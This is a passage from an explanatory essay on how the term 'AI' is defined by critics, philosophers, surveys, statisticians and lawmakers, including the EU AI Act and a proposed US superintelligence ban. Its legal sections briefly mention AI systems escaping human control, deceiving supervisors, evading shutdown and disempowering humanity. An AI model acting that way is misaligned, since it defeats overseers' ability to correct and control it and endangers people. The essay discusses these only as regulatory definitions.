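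She replies that a language model only outputs likely next words, and that the variety is in what people do with the text. This is defensible as a description of the mechanism, but at a low enough level a calculator also does only one thing, which is switch currents. Her reply also fits poorly with her own advice. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing systems by what people use them to do, and people use one chatbot for dozens of unrelated jobs.

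So "all" is too strong. A weaker version of her argument holds, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's point that progress in one type of AI may imply nothing about another. But when two products run on the same underlying model, success in one is some evidence about the other, so a buyer who reasons from one to the other isn't simply falling for marketing.

### What to say instead

In March 2022, the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law stopped using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work. Its director, Emily Tucker, wrote in *Artifice and Intelligence* (2022) that "artificial intelligence" now serves mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* similarly argues that such terms replace more precise descriptions and let companies market ordinary data processing as autonomous intelligence.

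Tucker set out four rules for the centre's staff:

- Say as specifically as possible what the technology is and how it works.
- Say when a company's or government's secrecy prevents anyone from knowing.
- Name the companies that make and spread the product.
- Attribute actions to people, never to the technology.

Under the third rule, for example, instead of writing that states use AI to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits, the centre would write that states have hired the company ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching algorithm. Under the fourth, it would replace "machine learning" with "machine training", which sounds like something a person does to a machine. Tucker presents the rules as a discipline for the centre's own thinking and says she isn't trying to create a taboo.

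The rewritten sentence is clearly better, but mostly because it contains more information. "States have hired ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching AI" would tell the reader nearly as much. Dropping the word "AI" helps by forcing lazy writers to find out what they are describing, but a conscientious writer can do that and still use the word.

AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning*, a web page arguing against the claim in its title, has the same problem with its main example. A company called Predictim claimed to screen babysitters with advanced artificial intelligence, which scanned their social media posts and scored them for things like bullying and "attitude". AI Myths rewrites the sales pitch using "natural language processing" and "computer vision", so that a parent might think to ask whether the program understands irony. But in the rewrite AI Myths also calls the tools "flawed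 and inaccurate" and says they wrongly flag posts by African Americans. That would put off any parent, whatever the company called its software.

Some critics want to replace the general term “AI” as well as describe particular products better. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) uses “probabilistic automation” for systems built on the statistical analysis of large datasets. AI Myths offers several other phrases and a tool for swapping them into sentences.

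| Replacement | Who uses or suggests it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Complex information processing | Newell and Simon, later AI Myths | Any boundary between AI and payroll software |
| Machine learning | AI Myths | Chess programs and expert systems that follow hand-written rules |
| Computational statistics | AI Myths | The same programs, and probably most lay readers |
| Cognitive automation | Chollet, AI Myths | The exclusion of pocket calculators |
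| Automated decision system | AI Myths, following the institute AI Now | Image generators and translation programs |
| Probabilistic automation | Inie and colleagues | Chess programs that only search, and readers who don't recognise the phrase |
| The specific task, method and maker | Tucker | A short name for the whole class |

Most of these phrases draw a new boundary, and some just move the problem to another word. AI Now defines an automated decision system as one that uses "automated reasoning" to assist or replace a human decision, and gives the example of a program that assigns children to schools. Someone who objects to "intelligence" should presumably object to "reasoning" too. "Automated decision system" is still useful when the focus is on decisions, and some laws use it instead of "AI". Tucker's approach avoids the boundary problem. It works well for a report about one product,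 but less well for a historian or headline writer who needs to mention many products at once.

### Willison's defence

The software developer Simon Willison tried to avoid the term "AI". For about a year he mostly wrote "large language models" instead, but he started every article by explaining that these were the technology behind ChatGPT. Once models could handle images, people began to write "large multimodal models", which also needed explaining. In January 2024 Willison announced that he would say "AI", arguing that people needed an agreed term and already understood this one.

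Willison knew that many readers associated the term with science fiction, so he told them that ChatGPT is "not AGI", which he thought was beyond debate. That claim is now disputed, because some people argue that AGI has already arrived. A writer in 2026 who wants to correct science-fiction expectations has to say what a system can and can't do, which is closer to Tucker's method than to Willison's.

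Two days later, Willison (2024) published a partial retraction, *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*. He apologised for attacking a straw man and for calling other people's objections unhelpful, which he now considered "rude and unfair". He also withdrew the implication that everyone else should follow his example. He accepted that there are many good arguments against the term and said he had been uncomfortable with it himself.

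He still chose to use the term, because he preferred explaining what the technology does to persuading people to rename it. He also still thought that more accurate terms were less widely understood. This position is more modest than his original one, and better. In his first post, he had assumed that readers understood the word because it was familiar, although he also said they needed help to overcome their "science fiction priors".

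Willison also quotes the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, who thinks many marketers and executives use "AI" because ordinary people misunderstand it. Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni on a similar practice they call strategic polysemy. Words like "hallucination" and "agent" have a narrow technical definition but also suggest something much more human. If "AI" works this way, a seller can let customers imagine a thinking machine and fall back on the technical meaning when challenged.

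But Lefkowitz adds that much of the deception is unintentional. Journalists, trade publications and competitors all say "AI", so a company that insists on "machine learning" has to explain itself to everyone. Each company might be happy to switch if the others did, but none gains by switching alone. This helps explain why even people who dislike the word keep using it, though it doesn't show that the word is harmless.

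### Artificial and intelligent

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends keeping the term vague. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from August 2025, he proposes that something is an AI if it is both artificial and intelligent. He thinks more elaborate definitions do worse. "Intelligent machines" may include people, since in one sense the human body is a machine. "Intelligent computers" could also include people if a computer is anything that follows the steps of a computation, because people sometimes do that. If "computer" means only familiar programmable digital computers, the definition excludes analog devices, which could in principle be intelligent. A definition that requires designing and building seems to exclude systems that arise through artificial evolution.

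He admits that "intelligent" is tricky too, and gives the example of a flywheel, a heavy wheel that steadies a rotating shaft by storing energy when the shaft speeds up and returning it when the shaft slows down. If responding usefully to one's surroundings were enough for intelligence, a flywheel would be intelligent. But if intelligence required much more flexibility, the programs of the 1960s to 1980s, which followed simple, rigid rules, would not count as intelligent, even though they are among the standard examples of AI.

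Schwitzgebel wants a "moderate-strength" understanding of both words that falls between these extremes, though he doesn't try to say exactly where. It would include the agreed examples and exclude whatever people ordinarily regard as natural or unintelligent. The chess program and the chatbot would be AI, because Deep Blue and ChatGPT are among his examples. The toaster and the abacus would not, nor presumably would the calculator. A spam filter that follows three fixed rules would be a borderline case, which Schwitzgebel could accept.

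His definition needs a little more agreement about its examples than there is. His list includes ELIZA, although Wooldridge said that keyword-matching chatbots were not AI. It also includes quantum computers, which are a kind of hardware and don't seem intelligent merely because of how they compute. The definition would still work without a few of its examples, and it describes well how people use the word. But it would be a poor rule for a court because it can't settle disagreements about whether an example counts as AI.

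Bender would say that he has left the ill-defined part undefined. He would probably agree, and answer that people can use a word competently without a definition. "Medicine" covers aspirin and insulin, which work in unrelated ways, and nobody proposes dropping it. The comparison only partly supports him, because most people know not to judge a diabetes treatment by how well a headache pill works, and Bender doubts that they are as careful with "AI".

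Because the term is vague, Schwitzgebel warns about claims that all AI must have some limitation. These claims usually assume something about how AI works, for instance that it is digital or runs on a computer. Suppose someone argues that digital computers can't be conscious, that AI runs on digital computers, and that therefore no AI can ever be conscious. The second premise may be true of current systems, but people could one day build AI partly out of living nerve tissue, and the argument wouldn't apply to it. Schwitzgebel points out that John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, two of the best-known sceptics about conscious AI, limited their arguments to designs familiar in the late twentieth century. He knows of no prominent argument that tries to rule out consciousness in every possible future AI.

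This warning doesn't apply to a claim about one kind of system, such as Bender's claim that language models only manipulate the form of language. Although Schwitzgebel keeps the term and Tucker gave it up, both would ask writers to specify which machines they mean before saying what those machines can't do.

### Does the word mislead anyone?

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Willison accepts that the term has problems, and Bender and Inie accept that technical descriptions mean little to the average user and that their own suggested wording may feel awkward at first. They disagree about whether a vague word gives readers false beliefs they wouldn't otherwise have, and whether a different word would prevent those beliefs.

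Tucker cites research by the FrameWorks Institute, which found that people don't know what AI is and assume it is smarter than they are. This shows that people have misconceptions, but not that the word causes them. The research also found that people thought of "predictive algorithms" as a kind of divination, which counts against her argument because the plainer name apparently didn't make the technology less mysterious.

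An experiment that Bender co-authored also gave her side little support. Inie and colleagues invented sixteen products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote two descriptions of each product, one in human-like language and one that avoided it. In each pair, the 954 participants saw one product described each way and chose the one they would trust more, or the one they thought would give better output. When asked about their own trust, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times (51 per cent) and the plain one 2,441 times, a difference that could be due to chance. They clearly preferred the human-like wording for some products and the plain wording for others.

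The plain version described an email assistant as "powered by automatic pattern matching" instead of artificial intelligence, and one participant commented that they trusted it with personal data more than "any AI". Another chose a legal program because they thought it didn't use neural networks, but the plain description had only renamed them "weighted networks". These people treated "AI" as a warning, and removing it misled them. But only a few participants made this mistake, and the experiment measured trust, not understanding. It also changed many words at once, so it provides little evidence about the effect of "AI" in particular. Other researchers have tested the label by itself and found some evidence that people expect more competence from "artificial intelligence" than from "decision support systems".

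A better test of Bender's argument would measure whether the shared name carries beliefs from one system to another. Everyone would read about a babysitter-screening program and estimate how often its scores are right. Half would first read that a separate program had passed a law exam. For some readers the researchers would call both programs "AI", and for the rest they would give the programs different names. If *e* is the average estimate for the screening program, the effect of the shared name is

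*S* = (*e*<sub>same name, news</sub> − *e*<sub>same name, no news</sub>) − (*e*<sub>different names, news</sub> − *e*<sub>different names, no news</sub>).

Suppose the news raises the estimate from 60 to 70 per cent when the programs share a name, and from 60 to 63 per cent when they don't. Then *S* is 10 minus 3, or 7 points. Subtracting the 3 points removes any optimism the news creates about technology in general.

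Half of each group should also read a short explanation of how the screening program works, since Tucker's rewritten sentences both change the name and add information. The researchers should include a second pair of products that run on the same model, to see whether readers miss that connection when the shared name is dropped. Bender and Inie expect odd phrases to become normal with use, so the researchers should repeat the test after participants have read the new terms for some weeks.

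If *S* were close to zero, Bender's claim that the grouping itself helps to sell unrelated products would be much weaker. If *S* were large but disappeared when readers got the explanation, Willison could reasonably keep using "AI" in explanatory articles, but advertisements that explain nothing would still mislead. If *S* stayed large despite the explanation, his strategy of keeping the word and teaching people what it means would not be enough.

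## How laws decide what counts as AI

Legislators who use the term "AI" in a statute usually have to specify which machines they mean. The legal scholar Paul Weitzel thinks most official definitions fail to do this. His 2025 law review article, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, examines 100 AI policies from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies.

### A hundred policies

Weitzel searched for policies specifically about AI that governments or international bodies had adopted. He used news reports, tracking services, law firms' client alerts, think tanks and searches for particular countries, and he doesn't claim the list is complete. Fifteen of the definitions come from the United States. He sorted every word of each definition into groups by hand, for example putting "learning" and "adapting" together.

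| What the policy mentions in defining AI | Policies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 |
| What the thing runs on, usually a machine | 48 |
| A "system" | 48 |
| Learning or adapting | 46 |
| Producing outputs | 42 |
| Imitating people | 36 |
| Objectives | 33 |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 |
| A particular technique, such as statistical modelling | 17 |
| No definition at all | 32 |

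Weitzel's main finding is that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a sundial or a dollar-store calculator, and that another third don't define AI. The "third" is the 32 policies in the last row, many of which are declarations or strategies that impose no duties on companies, such as the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a 2023 summit on AI safety. Governments can agree that AI carries risks without agreeing on what counts as AI. A missing definition matters more in binding law, and Weitzel says some binding laws lack one too.

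The sundial qualifies as AI because the drafters chose broad words. Some definitions cover any "engineered" system, and people design sundials using astronomical principles. Others require that a system "infers" something, and a sundial turns the angle of the sun into the hour. Weitzel argues that if inferring requires conscious reasoning, no machine does it and the law covers nothing, but if it doesn't, sundials infer too.

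A law can avoid this problem by listing the kinds of processing that count, without mentioning consciousness. Judges also don't have to read every word as broadly as possible, so the finding about sundials shows how badly the definitions are worded, not how courts would apply them.

Weitzel concludes that a universal legal definition of AI is probably impossible, although he promises a definition of his own in the introduction. He argues that nobody can define human intelligence or say where one piece of software ends and another begins. He advises legislators to decide whether they would rather a law cover too much or too little. A law on autonomous weapons should err towards covering too much, using broad terms that regulators can apply to new devices, while one on telemarketing should describe the harm precisely, even if it then covers too little.

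This advice is sensible for a law about one field, but less helpful for a law that covers toys, hiring and medical devices together, because each field may call for a different kind of error. It also doesn't specify how far a drafter should err or what words to use.

Weitzel suggests wording for particular problems. A law about employment could refer to "autonomy over termination" instead of autonomy in general. A law about powerful systems could require machine learning instead of inference. He admits that this would leave out programs that run entirely on hand-written rules, but thinks these have been too weak to matter. The requirement would exclude the sundial, but not a sales forecast made by fitting a straight line to past sales, since line-fitting can count as machine learning.

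### How the same wording spreads

Legislators mostly copy existing definitions of AI. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traced most of their definitions to a few sources, chiefly Russell and Norvig's textbook and the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Copying has made laws in different countries more alike, but it has also spread the ambiguities in the original definitions.

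The OECD has since changed its wording, in a revision that Weitzel dates to 2024.

| | 2019 | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goals | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Kinds of output | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" |

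Australia, Chile, Peru and the White House adopted the OECD's older language about objectives, while the European Union and the Council of Europe adopted the newer version. Governments that copied the OECD's definition can therefore define AI differently, depending on when they copied it.

The word "content" seems to have been added in response to chatbots and image generators, but it may not have changed which systems qualify. Language models work by prediction, so their essays already counted as "predictions" in the technical sense under the older wording.

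The change to "objectives" matters more. Weitzel objects that "human-defined objectives" would exclude a system that had escaped human control and was pursuing its own goals, which is the system a regulator would worry about most. He thinks the new wording has the same flaw, because he takes an implicit objective to be one that an explicit objective implies. The European Commission, which proposes and helps enforce EU law, reads the phrase in a way that still counts such a system as AI. In its view, people can deduce implicit objectives from how a system behaves, and these objectives may come from training data or from interaction with the environment.

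A handbook for lawmakers from Aspen Digital, part of an American think tank, sorts nearly all existing and proposed legal definitions into four families.

| Family | Where it began | What mainly decides whether a system is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | The US defence authorisation act for 2019 | Abilities, such as working in unpredictable circumstances without much oversight |
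| AI system | The OECD's 2019 recommendation | Producing outputs for some objective, with some autonomy |
| Automated decision system | The US Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill | The decisions it affects, whatever the technology |
| General-purpose AI | The EU's AI Act | Breadth of use |

ChatGPT's release led lawmakers to revise the definitions based on a system's abilities. The third family of definitions, based on the kind of decision involved, needed no update, because a loan decision is still a loan decision whether it comes from a chatbot or a spreadsheet.

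Aspen Digital found that drafters of AI laws often reuse a definition without the companion terms that limited it, such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision", which can change the definition's effect. Suppose one country defines AI broadly but regulates only high-risk AI, and a second country copies the definition into a law that requires every AI system to pass an annual audit. Spam filters would count as AI in both countries, but only the second would require audits of them.

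### The European definition, phrase by phrase

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system using a version of the OECD's revised wording, and this definition has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides that definition into seven elements. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025 and issued the version described here on 29 July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has said it will update them as new questions arise.

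| Phrase in the Act | Pocket calculator | Spam filter trained on sorted emails |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Yes | Yes |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Yes, barely | Yes |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Not required | Not required |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Arguably, getting the sum right | Yes, telling spam from other mail |
| "infers […] how to generate outputs" | No | Yes |
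| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Doubtful | Yes, a prediction or a decision |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Arguably, it changes a display | Yes, it moves messages |

*Machine-based*, in the Commission's reading, means that the system has to run on computation. That alone excludes the sundial.

The *autonomy* requirement is easy to meet. A system meets it if a person types in the input and the system produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. A calculator seems to pass, because someone who enters 7 × 8 hasn't specified 56. An abacus fails because its user moves every bead.

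*Adaptiveness* means that a system keeps learning while people use it. The word "may" makes this optional, so the phrase doesn't exclude any system.

In the EU's AI Act, the word *infers* separates a spam filter from a pocket calculator. The European Commission calls inference an "indispensable condition" and applies it mainly to how people built the system. Developers can meet the condition by using machine learning or by encoding knowledge from which the system reasons. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, says the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Commission doesn't mention pocket calculators, but it excludes ordinary spreadsheets and programs that calculate a population average, which do the same kind of work. It gives spam filters as an example of a system that learns from emails people have labelled.

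The result depends on the filter. One that blocks every message containing any of three forbidden words follows rules that a person wrote, so it isn't AI under the Act, though it is under the cognitive-labour criterion.

The protein-structure predictor and the chatbot also count as AI under the Act, since both learned from data. The toaster and a welding robot that repeats a programmed path don't count, though the Commission would include a robot arm that had learned to grasp objects by trial and error.

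### What the Commission excludes

The Commission lists four groups of software that may fall outside the definition even if they infer in a narrow way. Its general reason is that they have limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output by themselves.

| Group | Example | More specific reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aids to established mathematical methods | A model that speeds up a weather simulation | It makes computing more efficient but doesn't go beyond "basic data processing" |
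| Basic data processing | A database search, a sales chart | It follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by a set formula | It applies predefined rules instead of learning from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | A basic statistical rule performs as well |

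Excluding the chess program is surprising because it searches through possible moves, and the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI. The guidelines are also inconsistent about expert systems. One paragraph names early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, while another refers to "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

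In its discussion of mathematical methods, the Commission adds that long and settled use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. This makes the AI effect part of official guidance, since two systems could work in similar ways and the older one would be less likely to count as AI. The same passage mentions logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, as a traditional method. But the Commission also names fraud detectors trained on labelled transactions as AI, so a bank that built one with logistic regression could find support in the guidance for either classification.

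Weitzel thinks the idea of going beyond "basic data processing" is incoherent. He cites the mathematician Alan Turing, who described an imaginary machine that reads a symbol on a paper tape, changes it, moves one space and repeats. With the right rules and enough tape, this machine can carry out any computation that a computer can. Weitzel concludes that even the largest language model is only a large amount of basic data processing.

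Weitzel is right that the difference can't be in the elementary steps. But software built from the same steps can still differ in where its rules came from, and he relies on this difference himself when he recommends defining AI by machine learning. His argument works better against the Commission's exclusions based on performance or long use, which have no such clear basis.

### Why breadth costs little in Europe

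Weitzel complains that nearly every modern application is AI under the Act, including Microsoft Word and the game Minecraft. The guidelines would exclude a game whose programmers wrote all its rules, but Word also uses statistical models to predict how a sentence will end.

Classifying Word as AI has few legal consequences, though, because for most companies a product's purpose matters more than whether it is AI. The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many programs used to evaluate job applicants, decide school admissions or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The Act bans some other uses, such as tracking employees' emotions at work, except for health or safety reasons.

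The word "system" can still cause trouble for high-risk products because it can be unclear where a system ends. Weitzel imagines an app for hiring outdoor workers that needs a separate weather app to estimate how many people to hire. If the system includes everything the hiring app needs, the weather app's maker and the internet provider might have to follow rules about hiring. Similarly, a calculator program isn't AI by itself, but a court might decide it is part of an AI system when a chatbot uses it to add up an applicant's test scores.

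### A separate category for general-purpose models

A list of risky uses doesn't work well for a language model, because its developer can't know whether customers will use it to write poems or to sort job applications. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. These rules are the closest the Act comes to the view that generality matters most, but the Act doesn't reserve the word "AI" for such models.

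The rules are strictest for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must identify and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Each operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers.

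Developers often estimate the total with a rule of thumb,

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of text fragments it is trained on. For example, a model with 100 billion adjustable values and 15 trillion fragments of text would take about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments it would take 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and be over it, though the two models might be able to do exactly the same tasks.

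Developers can work out in advance whether a model will reach the threshold, and because the threshold applies to a model, nobody has to decide what counts as part of a system. EU law similarly applies stricter rules to online platforms once they reach 45 million monthly users.

Weitzel objects that legislators have to guess which measurement will track a model's power. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 model improved mainly by doing more computation after a user asked a question, which a limit on training doesn't count. The same year, California's legislature passed a bill, later vetoed, covering models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. Within four months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that beat several leading ones at mathematics and coding, and reported a training cost of about $5.5 million. Regulators also have the problem of checking what developers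 tell them. Some people doubted DeepSeek's figure, for example.

The EU's threshold is less rigid than the Californian one would have been. The Commission can change it, and can also consider a model's abilities and its number of users. Powerful models are therefore less likely to fall outside the rules, but developers lose some of the certainty that a numerical threshold was meant to provide.

The meaning of "model" can also be unclear. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. They propose that, for neural networks, a model is the trained values and their arrangement, while a system is the model plus other components, including a way to take in requests and return answers. A Chinese court used a similar distinction in the case of AlienChat, a chatbot app that produced obscene material. It convicted the app's developers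 but didn't blame the underlying model's developer, because it found that the parts added to the model had elicited the obscene output.

### A ban that depends on a definition

Definitions matter more when a law bans something. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI in the United States and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Violators could face up to twenty years in prison.

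*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts an AI system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across many domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The word "match" makes the ban much broader than its name suggests, because superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people, while AI that equals them is usually called AGI. Press accounts of the bill that the sponsors unveiled on 23 September describe it more narrowly. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already "match" people, since Chen and colleagues think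 current systems have human-level intelligence, but it would be harder to argue that they exceed them. Under either wording, a court would need to know whether to compare the system with an average adult or with the best expert in each field, and how many fields make a broad range.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's ability to modify its own functions, deceive people, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these characteristics.

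This criticism is strong if a single trait is enough to meet the definition and courts interpret the traits broadly. A poker program deceives people when it bluffs, and a spam filter that updates its own rules modifies its functions, but neither is close to superintelligent. A more careful definition could require that the system deceive the people who supervise it or redesign itself without their permission.

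At the unveiling, before Reason published its criticism, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But a bill can leave most AI alone and still ban the leading chatbots. The sponsors' summary is a better defence because it has the new agency supervising the *removal* of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands. That suggests developers could sometimes fix a system instead of destroying it, but a company facing criminal penalties would want this written into the statute.

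Everyday usage won't help a court much either. In the week of the unveiling, President Donald Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. If people followed his example, a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on all AI.

### Laws that don't define AI

Legislators can avoid many of these problems by regulating what people do with machines. Aspen Digital calls this the technology-neutral approach and points out that discrimination, unsafe products, deception and invasions of privacy are older than modern AI. A law against discrimination in hiring can apply equally to an employer who rejects women using a neural network and one who does so using a biased formula and a calculator, without anyone having to decide which of these tools is AI.

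Such laws may also last longer. Early American telecommunications law was written for telephone calls, each with its own circuit, so regulators struggled to classify networks that sent data in packets. A law written around today's language models could become outdated in the same way.

Avoiding the term "AI" doesn't remove every problem of definition. The New Zealand government's charter on the use of algorithms deliberately gives no technical definition and concentrates on algorithms that could do serious harm if they went wrong. Officials still have to judge which harms are serious, but that question is closer to what the public cares about than whether a program "infers".

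The approach works less well when a rule is meant to tell people about the technology. The AI Act requires companies to inform users that they are dealing with AI, and a company can't do this without knowing which of its products count as AI. A legislator could instead require disclosure for every automated reply, but this would also cover a recorded message giving a shop's opening hours.

It also works badly when one company builds a model and thousands of others use it. If a flaw in the model leads many employers to reject qualified applicants, a discrimination law that applies only to employers would hold each of them liable for a flaw that only the developer can fix. Legislators could try to reach the developer by extending liability to anyone who supplies hiring tools, but a general-purpose model isn't specifically a hiring tool.

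The most serious difficulty is harm that nobody can undo. Courts can order a lender to compensate someone it wrongly refused, and the threat of paying may make other lenders more careful. If Sanders and Casar are right that some systems could disempower humanity, a law that applies only after the harm would come too late. Legislators who want to stop people from building such a system have to describe it before it exists.

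## How counts and surveys change with the definition

Researchers have asked experts and the public what they mean by "AI", and statisticians count the papers and businesses that involve it. The statisticians must choose a definition before they count, and changing a few words of it can nearly double the result.

### What experts say they mean

*Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Monett and Lewis, 2018) reports on a survey that asked people from a range of professions about definitions of intelligence. Of 567 respondents, 58.6 per cent agreed with Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and no other definition had a higher share.

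That is about 332 people, and it is hard to say whom they represent. Lewis's invitation, *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, was open to anyone and asked recipients to forward it to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested. Lewis signed it on behalf of the AGI Sentinel Initiative, so the sample may lean towards people who follow AGI research, where Wang is well known. The survey was also about the word "intelligence", so someone can like Wang's definition and still call a chess program AI, although the program fails his test.

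*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) put similar questions to 303 researchers, mostly academics in Europe and North America, between November 2024 and January 2025. Given a list of ten criteria for intelligence, 86 per cent chose generalisation, 83 per cent chose adaptability and 83 per cent chose reasoning. This fits the support for Wang's definition, but respondents could choose as many criteria as they liked, so it is possible that few of them think adaptation is enough by itself.

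Only 29 per cent of the researchers agreed that the language-model systems of the time were intelligent. When they judged a list of living things and machines, these systems came between ants and amoebas. Those who gave AI as their own field were no more likely to agree, and about 73 per cent of them disagreed. This is awkward for Schwitzgebel's proposal that an AI is anything both artificial and intelligent, because most of these researchers would then have to say that ChatGPT isn't AI. He could answer that they were using a more demanding sense of "intelligent" than the moderate one he recommends.

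The 29 per cent figure reflects opinion two years ago, and today's models are much stronger. The answers about what the systems lacked are also doubtful. Only 53 per cent of respondents ticked "embodiment", though a system like ChatGPT plainly has no body, so many people evidently left a box blank without meaning that the systems had that ability.

To find out which machines people call AI, a survey has to ask about specific machines, not just about intelligence. In 2019, Krafft, Young and colleagues showed 98 AI researchers pictures and descriptions of six technologies and asked whether each was "an artificial intelligence (A.I.)-based technology" (*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, 2020).

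| Technology | Researchers who at least somewhat agreed |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automatic licence-plate reader | 80% |
| Software that compares police booking photos | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

Four in five researchers accepted a licence-plate reader as "AI-based", even though it does only one thing. This is fairly direct evidence that AI researchers, at least in 2019, did not reserve the term for general-purpose systems. The phrase "AI-based" weakens the evidence a little, because a researcher might think that a plate reader relies on AI techniques without wanting to call it "an AI". The Roomba divided researchers most. It does a physical job but has to find its way around the furniture, and the cognitive-labour criterion has trouble with the same kind of case.

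Krafft and colleagues also compared how researchers and policymakers define AI. Only 18 researchers wrote their own definitions, and 72 per cent of these fell on the rational side of Russell and Norvig's grid, where the standard is doing the right thing rather than resembling people. In a second survey, 86 researchers chose among four ready-made definitions, one for each cell of the grid, and 65 per cent picked one of the two rational ones. Definitions in policy documents more often emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. Krafft and colleagues examined 40 such documents, published between 2017 and 2019 by governments, companies and other organisations, and 57 per cent of the definitions they found made this comparison. Fifteen of the documents had no definition.

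Some of this evidence is weak. The two people who sorted the eighteen definitions at first agreed on only 56 per cent of them. The ready-made definitions also differed in ways other than their place in the grid. The example of rational thinking was Google's definition of AI as "computer programming that learns and adapts", which a researcher might have chosen because it mentions learning. But a cruder check gave the same result, with the word "human" appearing in 28 per cent of the researchers' definitions and 62 per cent of the documents'. Weitzel's later collection of policies looks similar. Of the 68 that define AI, 36 mention imitating people, though he counted any mention and not just the main emphasis.

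Krafft and colleagues conclude that definitions based on human likeness mostly fit hypothetical future machines, so policymakers who use them may neglect existing systems. This doesn't follow for all such definitions. Their example of the human-behaviour type, from the Alan Turing Institute, is nearly the same as Minsky's, which critics usually fault for covering too much, including calculators.

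Earlier research on city technology policy better supports the worry. It found that government employees did not regard license plate readers or photo-comparison software as AI. A city that asked its departments to list their AI systems could miss both, although most researchers would include them.

### Which papers are about AI

Analysts often count papers to find out which country leads in AI research, but they must first decide which papers are about AI. Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020), in *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, compared three ways of identifying AI papers among English-language articles published since 2010. They worked at CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University.

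| Method | How it identifies an AI paper | Papers found |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Looks for more than a hundred terms and patterns | 1.08 million |
| Elsevier's hybrid | Uses keywords, with machine learning to decide how much each one matters | 1.42 million |
| CSET's model | Uses a language model that has learned from the subject labels authors give their own papers | 1.73 million |

All three methods picked out the same 504,000 papers. To get the overlap, one divides this by the number of papers that at least one method picked out:

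overlap = 504,000 / 2,680,000 ≈ 18.8 per cent.

This measure is strict because the lists differ in length. Even if each shorter list had fallen entirely inside the longer ones, the overlap would have been only 62 per cent (1.08 / 1.73), though that is still far above the actual 18.8 per cent. The overlap was higher, at 32 per cent, among the most-cited one per cent of articles.

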